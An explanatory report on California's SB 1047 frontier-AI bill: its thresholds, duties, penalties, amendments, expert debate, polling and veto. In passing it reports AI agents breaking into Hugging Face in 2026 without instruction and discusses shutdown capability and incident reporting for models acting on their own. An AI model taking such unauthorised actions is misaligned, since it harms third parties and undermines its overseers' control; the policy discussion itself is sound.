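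Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Both houses had passed it by 29 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Legislators changed the bill a great deal before passing it. The California Legislature's first version, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), relied much more on rules the state could enforce before any harm occurred than the version it passed, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

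### Which models?

The final bill covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The developer would estimate this cost. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an official analysis from June, estimated that the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth of that computation.

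The February version had no cost test and also covered smaller models that could match the performance of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations on standard benchmarks. That rule would have continued to cover highly capable models as training became more efficient, but it would also have applied to more companies, including smaller ones, each year. Legislators dropped it and added the cost test. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that supporters of AI regulation thought the change weakened the bill's original purpose and would shorten its useful life.

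The bill's thresholds probably wouldn't have stayed useful for long. Figures in *Certified Safe* imply that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $75 million by 2026, below the bill's $100 million minimum, so the bill wouldn't have covered the resulting model. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the number of operations but not the cost minimum, which would have risen with inflation. The Assembly committee accepted that the Legislature might have to change that minimum later.

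The bill set a separate threshold for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. A company that used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model would have become the developer of a new covered model and taken on all the duties. Below that threshold, the original developer was supposed to remain responsible.

The Assembly committee doubted that any developer could guarantee the safety of a model that other people could alter so much. OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words). According to leaked figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. Someone could therefore make a safe model dangerous with far less computing than the threshold.

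The final wording also seems to contain a mistake. Its list of altered copies that count as derivatives of a covered model includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes a copy that a criminal downloads and retrains for $1,000 to remove its safeguards. A court could probably have avoided this problem, because the bill also required the original developer to guard against harms that its own model "materially enabled".

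### What counted as a critical harm?

The duties were about preventing "critical harms", which the California Legislature defined as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it
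- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

For the third kind, the crime had to require intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The bill didn't define how many deaths or injuries counted as "mass casualties". Shutting down a hospital chain at a cost of $10 billion would clearly count, but the suicides and delusions in the recent lawsuits against chatbot companies would not.

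The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* why the word "ordinary" matters. If a model pieced together obscure virology papers to help somebody release a bioweapon, the exclusion wouldn't protect its developer just because an expert could have found the same papers.

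An earlier draft had a much broader exclusion, for any harm that would have been about as easy to cause without the model. The Assembly committee pointed out that this might excuse the maker of a robot that stabbed people, because the maker could have stabbed them without the robot.

### From the safety plan to the whistleblower

Suppose the final bill had applied to Heron, the imaginary model from the *Certified Safe* licensing scheme. Heron's training run is over the compute threshold, and we can assume the computing costs $300 million.

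Before training started, the company would have to write a safety and security protocol describing how it planned to test Heron for critical harms, how the tests allowed for later changes to the model, and when it would shut Heron down. The protocol would have to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The company would publish the protocol, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed, and send a copy to the attorney general, who could ask for the full version. The company would also have to protect Heron against sophisticated hackers and put senior staff in charge of compliance.

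Under SB 1047, Heron would write its own list of requirements, and nobody in government would approve the protocol. *Certified Safe* would have the regulator write the list.

The company would also need to be able to stop Heron's training promptly and shut down every copy it controlled. The requirement didn't cover copies that other people had downloaded, so it was weaker than Russell's 2023 proposal for a way to shut down every copy of a system. According to the Assembly committee, a developer could build the shutdown mechanism into its hardware and wouldn't have to put a "kill switch" in the model.

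The bill would also have applied to companies that rent out very large computing clusters. If a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to cut off its access. The smallest cluster covered by this rule could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to exceed 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days. The operator would have had to keep its records for seven years and show them to the attorney general on request. The records would have helped the state find a secret training run, but only if it already had a reason to request them.

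After training, the company would have to assess whether Heron could cause a critical harm, and keep records of the tests detailed enough for someone else to repeat them. This would have to happen before the company used Heron for anything except training, reasonable evaluation or complying with the law. The February version had applied only to "commercial, public, or widespread use". The final version therefore also covered a company that used Heron only internally, a case that a licence for deployment alone would miss.

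The company couldn't use or release Heron if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This is the strictest duty in the bill and the one most like a licence condition. But the company would decide for itself whether the risk was unreasonable, and the bill set no number or test for this. Within 30 days of Heron's first use or release, and every year afterwards, a senior executive would sign a statement of compliance for the attorney general. The statement would have to include an assessment of the harms Heron might cause and the risk that the protocol wouldn't prevent them.

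From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each year whether the company was complying, and the company would have published a version of the report. The June draft was much stricter, requiring a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before a company could use or release a covered model from 2028. In practice, that certificate would have been a licence. The Assembly committee insisted that the bill did "not create a state-sponsored licensing regime", which was strictly speaking true because private auditors would have issued the certificates. The final bill dropped the certificate but brought the first audits forward by two years.

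The bill would have required the company to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Reportable incidents would have included the theft of a model, the failure of important safety controls, and a model acting by itself in ways no user had requested, but only if the incident made a critical harm demonstrably more likely.

Finally, the bill would have barred the company from stopping staff from going to the attorney general or the state's labor commissioner, or punishing them for it, if they had reasonable cause to think that it was breaking these rules. The same protection would have applied if they had reasonable cause to think that any AI model, even a small one, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would have covered contractors and unpaid safety advisers as well as employees. The law firm Orrick (2024) noted in July that the bill didn't make clear whether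 staff could also report concerns about models that their employer used but hadn't built.

### What would a careless developer pay?

Under SB 1047, only the attorney general could have sued a developer for breaking the bill's safety duties. Victims would have gained no new right to sue, but they would have kept their existing rights, because the bill stated that it didn't limit any other law. Gabriel Weil wants AI safety laws to include this kind of savings clause.

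Most of the important duties required "reasonable care", the standard in ordinary negligence law. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive, so the bill didn't create a safe harbour. A developer could have followed a typical protocol faithfully and still lost in court if the whole industry was careless.

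The bill would have capped the civil penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for later violations at 30%. Heron's developer could have paid up to $30 million for a first violation and $90 million for a later one. Critical harms that the bill defined by monetary damage started at $500 million, so these penalties would have been at most 6% and 18% of the damage. The first penalty would have been at most 0.3% of the damage from the $10 billion hospital disaster.

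With a 1% chance of disaster each year, the expected annual penalty is $300,000, which would hardly affect the developer's decision about the $50 million testing programme. Most of the financial pressure would have to come from damages. The attorney general could also seek these, along with punitive damages under California's existing rules. The February version of the bill referred to damages for "persons aggrieved", but the final version doesn't specify whose losses the state could claim for or who would get the money.

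The bill addressed a developer's inability to pay only where a company had caused it on purpose. If related companies had structured themselves to avoid liability unreasonably, and this would stop the state from collecting, a court could hold them all liable for the full amount. A developer also couldn't use its contracts to pass its liability on to customers. The bill had no remedy for cases where an honest start-up had $2 billion and the damages were higher.

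*Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* (Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) listed four conditions for making a developer pay damages: its model exceeded the thresholds, the model caused or materially enabled a critical harm, a search engine or weaker model would not have served just as well, and the developer failed to take reasonable care. This describes the central case fairly, but civil penalties could have applied more widely. A violation that injured one person, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety would have been enough, even without a critical harm.

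The difference could have mattered when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Suppose SB 1047 had been in force and the models were large enough to be covered. The break-in almost certainly did less than $500 million of damage, so it wouldn't have been a critical harm, and the bar on using a dangerous model might not have applied because OpenAI was testing its models. But OpenAI would still have owed the duties that began before training, including reasonable care to stop its models from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If the state proved that poor containment had breached this duty and damaged Hugging Face's property, a first violation could have cost OpenAI $30 million for a model like Heron, far more than the $2,500 fines in California's actual lawsuit.

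### The August amendments

Wiener agreed to many amendments on 15 August, two weeks before the final votes. The table is based mainly on Calvin's overview, and his organisation supported the bill and had a reason to present the changes as sensible compromises. "Prior regulation" here means rules that the state can enforce before anyone gets hurt.

| Before 15 August | After | Which way it moved the bill |
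|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties for violations even without harm | Penalties only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety | From prior regulation towards liability |
| A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division | An existing agency sets thresholds, guidance and audit rules, which a nine-member board must approve | Away from prior regulation |
| Certificates of compliance under penalty of perjury | Statements to the attorney general, with no new criminal penalty | Away from prior regulation |
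| "Reasonable assurance" that a model won't pose an unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid that risk | Towards liability for negligence |
| The developer specifies its tests before training | The developer records its tests before use or release | Slightly away from prior regulation |
| Courts can explicitly order a developer to shut down or delete a model | Courts can grant ordinary injunctions | Slightly away from prior regulation |
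| Optional guidance for auditors | Binding rules, and penalties for auditors who knowingly lie | Towards prior regulation |
| Full protocols and audit reports go to the new agency | The public sees redacted versions, and the attorney general can ask for the rest | Helps both, because outsiders can spot weak plans and use them as evidence |
| No minimum cost for fine-tuning | Companies that spend less than $10 million on fine-tuning have no duties as developers | Less of both for small companies |

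The change to penalties was probably the most important. If Heron's developer never wrote a protocol, the earlier text would have let the state fine the company for that alone. The final text would have allowed a fine only after the violation had hurt somebody, damaged property or led to its theft, or created an imminent threat. The attorney general could still have asked a court to order the company to write a protocol, but Calvin notes that California courts grant such orders only to prevent irreparable injury.

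After the amendments, the bill's duties were still mandatory, and a company that caused a disaster through carelessness could have faced damages far larger than the penalties. But a company that broke the rules and avoided disaster by luck might never have paid anything. A critic in Tech Policy Press argued that the amendments effectively erased the bill's enforcement mechanisms and turned its requirements into suggestions, which is too strong overall but fair for companies in this second group. This gap weakens a law meant to prevent catastrophes, because even very reckless developers will usually be lucky enough not to cause one.

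Removing the perjury provision mattered less than it might seem because, according to Calvin, lying to the state would still have been illegal under existing law on false documents. Losing the Frontier Model Division mattered more in the long run. The small office would have reviewed developers' certificates and advised the attorney general. It would have had no licensing power, but its staff would have learned how to evaluate safety plans, a skill that a future licensing agency would need.

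"Reasonable care" was the last step in a gradual softening of the bill. In February, a developer could avoid most of the duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. According to MultiState, legislators later changed this to "reasonable assurance". In June they removed the exemption, so every covered model had to go through testing, but they kept "reasonable assurance" as the standard for safety protocols. Both phrases are about the model, so a developer who can't tell whether its model is dangerous can't honestly meet either standard. Because reasonable care is about the developer's behaviour, a company that ran every sensible test and still wasn't sure could pass, as long as releasing the model wasn't an unreasonable risk.

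The February version would also have barred developers from beginning to train a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The final version dropped this ban but would still have required developers to take precautions before training.

### Compared with the scientists' proposals

In a letter supporting the bill on 7 August, reported by TIME, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Lawrence Lessig acknowledged that it demanded little, with no licensing regime, no requirement to get permission before training, and a reliance on companies to assess their own risks. Later amendments softened the bill further.

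The final bill was closest to the consensus paper on liability, since both would have held developers responsible for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. It also included the whistleblower protection, incident reports and outside audits that Bengio and colleagues had asked for. But they wanted auditors to examine the model itself from the start of development, while the bill's auditors would mainly have checked whether the company was following the rules.

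| | What Bengio and colleagues asked for | SB 1047 as passed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Key information on frontier systems and their data sets, throughout their life | A published protocol before training, yearly compliance statements after first use, and incident reports | A register, and any duty to report a model's size or training data |
| Licensing | Governments ready to license exceptionally capable future systems and halt their development | No licence; the developer decides whether the risk is unreasonable, and the state can ask a court to step in | A regulator with the power to refuse, or any preparation for one |
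| Burden of proof | Developers show that risks are within limits the government has set | Developers test their own models, but in court the state has to prove a violation | A government limit on risk, and an official who judges the safety case before release |
| Liability | Developers answer for foreseeable and preventable harm, and for safety claims that prove false | The attorney general can sue over a lack of reasonable care, and misleading statements about the protocol can break the law | Liability for an honest safety claim that turns out to be wrong |

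## Why did senior scientists back SB 1047, and why did others oppose it?

On 7 August 2024, three weeks before the California Assembly voted on SB 1047, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Lawrence Lessig wrote to Governor Newsom and the leaders of both houses in support of the bill. The day before, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li published an article against it. The press often calls Bengio and Hinton "godfathers of AI" and Li the "godmother of AI", so politicians on either side could quote a famous scientist.

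### "The bare minimum"

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology". They pointed out that it did not require licences, or permission before training or release, and did not impose strict liability even after a catastrophe.

Much of the scientists' case for SB 1047 was that the largest AI companies had already promised to do what it required. At the White House in 2023 and the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading developers agreed to test their models for severe risks. In Seoul they also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a set limit. But nobody could enforce these promises, and a company that broke one could get ahead of rivals that kept theirs. Bengio told TIME that he didn't expect companies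 "locked in their race for market share" to solve the problem by themselves.

The four professors strongly supported the bill's whistleblower protections, citing employees who had described "reckless" development at some companies. These protections matter more when a bill lets developers assess their own risks, because an employee may be the only person who can tell the state that an assessment is false.

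The professors would have preferred a federal law, but Congress was deadlocked. The Supreme Court had also just made it harder for federal agencies to apply old laws to AI by ending Chevron deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The professors thought California could lead, as it had on green energy and consumer privacy. Because the bill covered any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based, companies could avoid it only by leaving the California market. The professors called it absurd to expect large companies to abandon the world's fifth-largest economy over basic safety tests.

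Some investors had dismissed the risks as science fiction. Bengio and colleagues replied that, if so, companies had nothing to fear from being accountable for them. Under the final bill, a company whose model never hurt or threatened anybody would indeed have paid no penalties, but it would still have paid for audits, safety plans and lawyers.

### Why back a bill without licences?

In December 2023, Bengio told the Senate that the government should treat a potentially dangerous system as unsafe until its developer proved otherwise. Eight months later, he supported SB 1047, which let developers decide for themselves whether their systems were safe enough.

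The consensus paper, published eleven weeks before their letter, partly explains this. It called for liability, audits and incident reports immediately, but licensing only once AI became exceptionally capable. SB 1047 roughly matched the first stage but did nothing to prepare for the second.

They also thought time was short. Their letter warned that some catastrophic risks could emerge "within years, rather than decades", and it described the bill as a first step. Holding out for licensing would probably have got them nothing, because no US legislature was close to passing it. Listing the missing remedies was also good tactics because it made the bill look moderate to legislators who were hearing that it was extreme.

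Bengio's defence of the bill was still slightly awkward. In a Fortune article on 15 August, he wrote that "we cannot let corporations grade their own homework", just after explaining that the bill relied on developers to assess their own risks. The two statements are compatible only because outside auditors would later have checked whether the company followed its plan, and the attorney general could have sued if carelessness led to harm.

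The professors expected the bill to increase public confidence in AI companies. That would be a benefit if the safety checks worked, but otherwise the confidence would be misplaced. The professors didn't discuss whether a weak law might delay a stronger one.

### Academics and company employees

About 80 academics, nearly half of them PhD students, signed the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*. They said they had "differing views about the bill and the risks it would address", but all wanted the bill to become law. The signatories included Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Lessig, the statistician Bin Yu, and AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley professor who studies Silicon Valley's economy.

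Their argument relied more on economics. Somebody has to bear the cost when an AI system causes harm, and they thought it should be whoever could best have prevented it. They also argued that if the threat of liability stops a company from releasing a model, this "could only be because the developer itself believes the risk" is too high. That goes too far, because a company might believe its model is safe but fear that a court will disagree, or it might decide that a small profit isn't worth years of litigation.

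On 9 September, after the bill had passed, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta urged Newsom to sign it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* put their number at around 120. They included Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems. The employees said it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm.

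The letter was useful evidence on whether the science of testing was ready, which opponents had denied. Some of the signatories worked for companies that opposed the bill, so they weren't just repeating their employers' views. But the 120 signatories were a small fraction of those companies' staff, and people who worry about AI risks were more likely to sign.

### Fei-Fei Li and the future of open models

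Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...*, argued that SB 1047 would most harm academics, the public sector and small companies, which already had less money and computing power than the technology giants.

Li's best argument was that the bill could deprive universities of the models they study. A university can't afford to train a frontier model, so its researchers use models that companies such as Meta allow anyone to download. The bill wouldn't have applied to those researchers, but it would have applied to Meta if Meta trained a large enough model. If Meta expected to be liable for what strangers did with that model, it might stop publishing the weights. Li asked how universities could train the next generation of AI researchers without such models.

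Some evidence suggested that companies would hold models back. In a letter to Senator Wiener on 7 August, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, noted that Meta had recently decided not to release advanced multimodal models (which handle images and sound as well as text) in Europe because of regulations there (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). The next day, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that develop or share open software and models, wrote to Wiener that they supported the bill's goals but thought its text would harm open-source development. Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, later told Roll Call that the bill would make a model's creator responsible for "the whole chain of innovation" built on it (*Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024).

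Li's objection to the "kill switch" was weaker. She wrote that the bill would require developers to be able to shut down any large model at any time, so programmers would fear losing the models they had built on. But according to TIME, legislators had already exempted models no longer under the developer's control, such as downloaded copies. Lofgren repeated the claim the day after Li's article appeared.

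Bengio pointed out the exemption in his reply to Li and said it was meant to let open-source developers comply. He said he was a lifelong supporter of open source, but not as "an end in itself". People were using one open model to generate child pornography on a massive scale, he wrote, and nobody could recall the model, although its terms of use banned this. He accepted that developers of much more advanced open models would struggle to comply with SB 1047, and he thought a democratic process, rather than the most reckless company, should weigh the risks and benefits.

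Bengio thought the bill should stop some releases of open models, and Li thought this would do too much harm. Bengio didn't explain in his reply how universities would study frontier models if companies kept them closed. CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, might have helped, but amendments had reduced it to a feasibility study, according to R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024).

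Li and Bengio each had a connection to the side they supported, though this doesn't make their arguments wrong. Li had founded an AI start-up, World Labs, with money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill. According to a note at the end of Bengio's article, Wiener's office had helped to arrange it.

### Should the maker of a motor answer for a bomb?

Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, thought the bill made a more basic mistake by regulating a technology instead of its uses. In *The Problem With California’s AI Bill* (TIME, 2024), he compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The motor's manufacturer can't guarantee that nobody will put it in a bomb, so he argued that legislators should regulate the blender and the bomb rather than the motor. He cited the US Senate's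 vote to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue as a good example of this approach.

Regulating how AI is used, rather than the models themselves, is sensible for most AI products. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool knows far more about its patients than the company that trained the underlying model, and regulators can easily find the hospital. But this approach doesn't work well for terrorists, who ignore rules about how to use AI. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* asks what the "application" would be if a criminal used a model to cause massive damage. A criminal also can't pay for $10 billion of damage. And when a model breaks into a computer without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026, there may be no downstream user to regulate.

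Ng's motor comparison also overstates what the bill demanded, which was reasonable care rather than a guarantee. When Li made a similar claim, Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that developers would not have to predict every use, only take reasonable precautions against a short list of extreme harms.

Ng had a stronger point about cost. He wrote that developers already found the bill's requirements confusing and would have to hire "armies of lawyers". The R Street Institute and seven other organisations gave an example in their letter to Newsom. The bill's $100 million threshold used the average market price of cloud computing, but nobody knows that average because large customers negotiate their own prices. A company planning to spend $95 million might therefore not know whether the law applied to it. This is a flaw, though it affects only companies near the threshold.

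Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, thought the supporters were wrong about AI itself. After Hinton endorsed the employees' letter, LeCun wrote that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, according to VentureBeat. He blamed inexperience, naivety about how hard the next steps would be, and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead". Inexperience can't explain Hinton's support, though it might explain the views of some young engineers.

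### Democrats in Congress and the AI companies

Lofgren opposed the bill partly because the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". Developers had no standard test for determining with confidence whether their models might cause a critical harm, so she thought it premature to base liability on such tests. She also preferred to deal with problems people could already see, such as discrimination and deepfakes.

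On 15 August, she and seven other California Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. They wrote that it created "unnecessary risks for California’s economy with very little public safety benefit". Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", according to Fortune (2024).

Dario Amodei had made the same point about immature science to the Senate in 2023, but he wanted mandatory testing anyway. The academics who supported SB 1047 answered that companies were already testing their models and had promised to continue. Lofgren had said that companies would have to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that didn't exist yet. Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill, replied to the House Democrats in *Setting the Record Straight*. In it,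 Sunny Gandhi wrote that the bill didn't require this and that the institute had published relevant guidance in July.

A milder version of the objection still holds, because developers wouldn't have known exactly which precautions a court would consider reasonable. But they already face that uncertainty. Kohler and Klaus (2024) point out in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that ordinary negligence law requires developers to take reasonable care, and that the bill would mostly have clarified what this involves.

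The amendments of 15 August didn't change the Democrats' minds. Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the speaker of the Assembly, praising the new public reporting rules and the whistleblower protection but arguing that Californians could still download a dangerous open model published in another state. The bill reduced this problem by covering any large developer that did business in California, but it could have missed a foreign company that did no business there. Lofgren and Eshoo wanted federal controls on the physical tools needed for biological and chemical attacks, which would help prevent those attacks but not cyberattacks.

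OpenAI also preferred federal rules. It argued that dangers such as biological weapons were a matter of national security and so better handled by the federal government than by states, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). That is a fair point about expertise, and it is consistent with Sam Altman's request to Congress in 2023 for a federal licensing agency. But Congress hadn't created one and a law that strict couldn't pass, so in practice OpenAI was opposing a milder bill that had a chance.

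Anthropic had objected to an earlier version of the bill, but after the August amendments it said that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". It also warned, based on its work with biological and cybersecurity experts, that serious misuse was possible, perhaps within one to three years. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported the bill, while Google and Meta opposed it.

### Where the scientists really disagreed

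Kohler and Klaus found that supporters and opponents mostly wanted both innovation and safety, but disagreed about how likely the harms were and how soon they might come. This was probably the most important disagreement. People who expect a model to help terrorists make a virus by 2027 will accept some damage to open research to prevent it, unlike people who consider this a fantasy.

Neither side could prove its case in 2024. The professors admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, and the opponents were right that no model had yet caused mass casualties. But the bill covered only models more capable than any that existed, and the absence of past disasters is weak evidence about how safe those models would be.

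Events since then have mostly borne out the supporters' view of how fast AI would progress. LeCun thought they had a distorted view of near-term AI, which looks wrong, at least about hacking, given what Mythos and the agents that broke into Hugging Face could do by 2026. The professors also predicted that it would become "even more evident within a year" that weakening the bill was a mistake, but no disaster on the scale of the bill's critical harms had happened by then.

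They also disagreed about how much a developer can foresee. Li and Ng emphasised that nobody can predict every use of a general-purpose model. Supporters replied that a developer only needs to know whether its model would substantially help a criminal cause one of a short list of harms, not which criminal will use it, and that it can test for this. But tests miss things, and they are least helpful for an open model, whose developer can foresee that somebody will remove the safeguards but can't stop them after release.

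The two sides disagreed less about open models than the public argument suggested. Both expected liability to make companies publish fewer powerful models. The academics who backed the bill wrote that this "would not be a bad thing" if companies held back only the models with real and unreasonable risks. Li and Ng feared that companies would hold back harmless models too, and Ng added that open models make AI safer because outside researchers can find their faults. Whether liability would hold back more dangerous models or more harmless ones would depend on how cautious company lawyers were, and no scientist on either side had special knowledge of that.

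### Did the scientists change any votes?

The state Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1 on 21 May. The Assembly passed the amended version 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it 30 to 9 the next day, according to Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Press counts differ slightly. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) gives the Assembly vote as 49 to 15.

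There is no direct evidence that the scientists' letter changed a vote. The Senate had supported the bill almost unanimously before the letter was written, and votes against it there rose from one to nine afterwards. The technology industry and members of Congress campaigned hard against the bill that summer, so the increase doesn't show that the letter backfired. Bengio and Hinton had supported the bill before August and could have influenced the first vote, but nobody has shown that they did.

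The bill's text moved away from what the scientists wanted. Wikipedia attributes the August amendments, which weakened the bill's enforcement, to industry advice. In an article published the same day, Bengio had welcomed further changes to meet industry's concerns as long as they kept to the spirit of the bill. But legislators kept the safety plans, testing, audits and whistleblower protection that the professors had asked them not to remove. The letter may have helped, but so may Wiener, who had written those measures into the bill.

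The scientists were more clearly useful as authorities. Gandhi told the House Democrats that they should listen first to "the experts who laid the very foundation for the field", and named Bengio and Hinton. Opponents cited Li in the same way. CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce's news service, quoted her article at length. Pelosi cited her as California's top AI academic, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that published the supporters' account of the campaign.

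### What did voters think?

Polls put support for the bill anywhere between 28% and 78%, depending largely on how the question described it.

David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) found 77% support for SB 1047 in May. Its summary doesn't name a client, but the bill's sponsors often quoted it. Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, paid for a national poll with nearly the same wording and published it in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). Both questions mentioned biological weapons and attacks on the power grid, and neither included an argument against the bill.

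The poll that found 28% support was slanted much more strongly, and against the bill. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported the results for the polling firm Bold Decision, and the California Chamber of Commerce promoted them. The firm told respondents that small start-ups might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for disobeying "state bureaucrats", but the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Wiener said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring", according to The American Prospect.

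The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, tried to settle the argument by writing a poll with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill. The question mentioned the audits, the new state board and the possible lawsuits, then gave the main arguments on each side. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 2.5 times as many voters supported the bill as opposed it. AIPI's own July poll, reported in *New Poll*, had found similar support.

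| Poll (2024) | Who answered | What the question told them | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | 800 likely California voters | Companies must test for catastrophic harm and add safeguards | 77% | Not reported |
| AIPI, July | California voters | The bill's main duties, with arguments for and against | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | 1,005 likely California voters | Fines for small start-ups, and companies leaving the state | 28% | 46% |
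| Economic Security Project Action, September | 1,136 registered voters across the US | Nearly the same as in May | 78% | 12% |
| AIPI with Ball, September | 1,018 likely California voters | The bill's main duties, with arguments agreed by both sides | 62% | 25% |

The poll by AIPI and Ball is the best guide to public opinion, because each side could remove wording that favoured the other. It suggests that most Californians liked the idea once it was explained to them, though it can't show how much they cared. The sponsors' figure of 80% support comes from a second question in the national poll, on whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, with no option to answer "unsure".

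When the same poll listed prominent supporters, including Hinton, Bengio and Musk, alongside opponents such as Pelosi, 48% of respondents sided with the supporters and 33% with the opponents. That 15-point lead is much smaller than the 37-point lead on the first question. The names don't seem to have helped, but they may not have caused the drop, since the questions also differed in other ways.

### Newsom's veto

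Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, a day before his deadline. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) rejected the arguments, made by many opponents, that AI posed no serious danger and that regulation should be left to the federal government. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said that a California-only approach might well be warranted. He objected to how the bill worked.

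Newsom's first objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". The bill did have this weakness, but legislators had narrowed it to protect smaller companies, and most opponents had made the opposite complaint, that it would burden small developers. Newsom's objection was a reason to add a second law for small models, since leaving the large ones uncovered as well made nobody safer.

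He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large model, which is Ng's argument about uses. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, made a similar point in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, saying that the safeguards seemed like overkill for an AI designed to write poetry. They would be overkill for a model that could only write poetry, but a model that cost $100 million to train can usually do much more, and a company that sells it as a poetry tool can't be sure that nobody will ask it about viruses. The bill's duties concerned mass casualties and similar disasters, so they would have had little effect on how a company handled requests for poetry.

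Finally, Newsom wanted rules that were based on evidence about how AI systems were developing and could keep up with the technology. The bill would have done more to meet both demands than he suggested. It would have made companies test their models and keep detailed records, which would have produced some of the missing evidence. "Reasonable care" would have become stricter as safety methods improved, and a state agency could have changed the computing threshold. The R Street Institute and its allies had attacked the bill for giving the agency that power. Newsom's objection was stronger for the $100 million minimum, which the agency couldn't have changed.

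Newsom's reasons support amending the bill better than they support having no law at all, so some supporters looked for other motives. Anonymous sources told Astral Codex Ten that they suspected wealthy donors who opposed the bill had influenced him, but they gave no direct proof. Newsom mentioned in his message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Even without outside pressure, a governor could reasonably worry about driving them away.

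Lofgren praised the veto and repeated that AI risk was a federal matter, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). Wiener said in a statement that the companies building this technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Roll Call reported. Overriding the veto would have required two-thirds of each house, including 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had won.

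On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts led by Li would help design new safeguards (Fortune, 2024). A year later, he signed SB 53, a narrower law on frontier AI that shares some features with SB 1047, including protection for whistleblowers (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

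## What became of these remedies after the veto?

In the two years after Newsom's veto, California and New York passed laws that make the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents. Illinois passed one requiring yearly outside audits. California and New York don't require a licence to release a model, and their laws don't give disaster victims a new right to sue. In 2025, several of the scientists who had called SB 1047 a bare minimum supported a California bill that would have shielded some developers from lawsuits. By autumn 2026, they were campaigning for outside evaluators and an international body on AI security.

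### The California report

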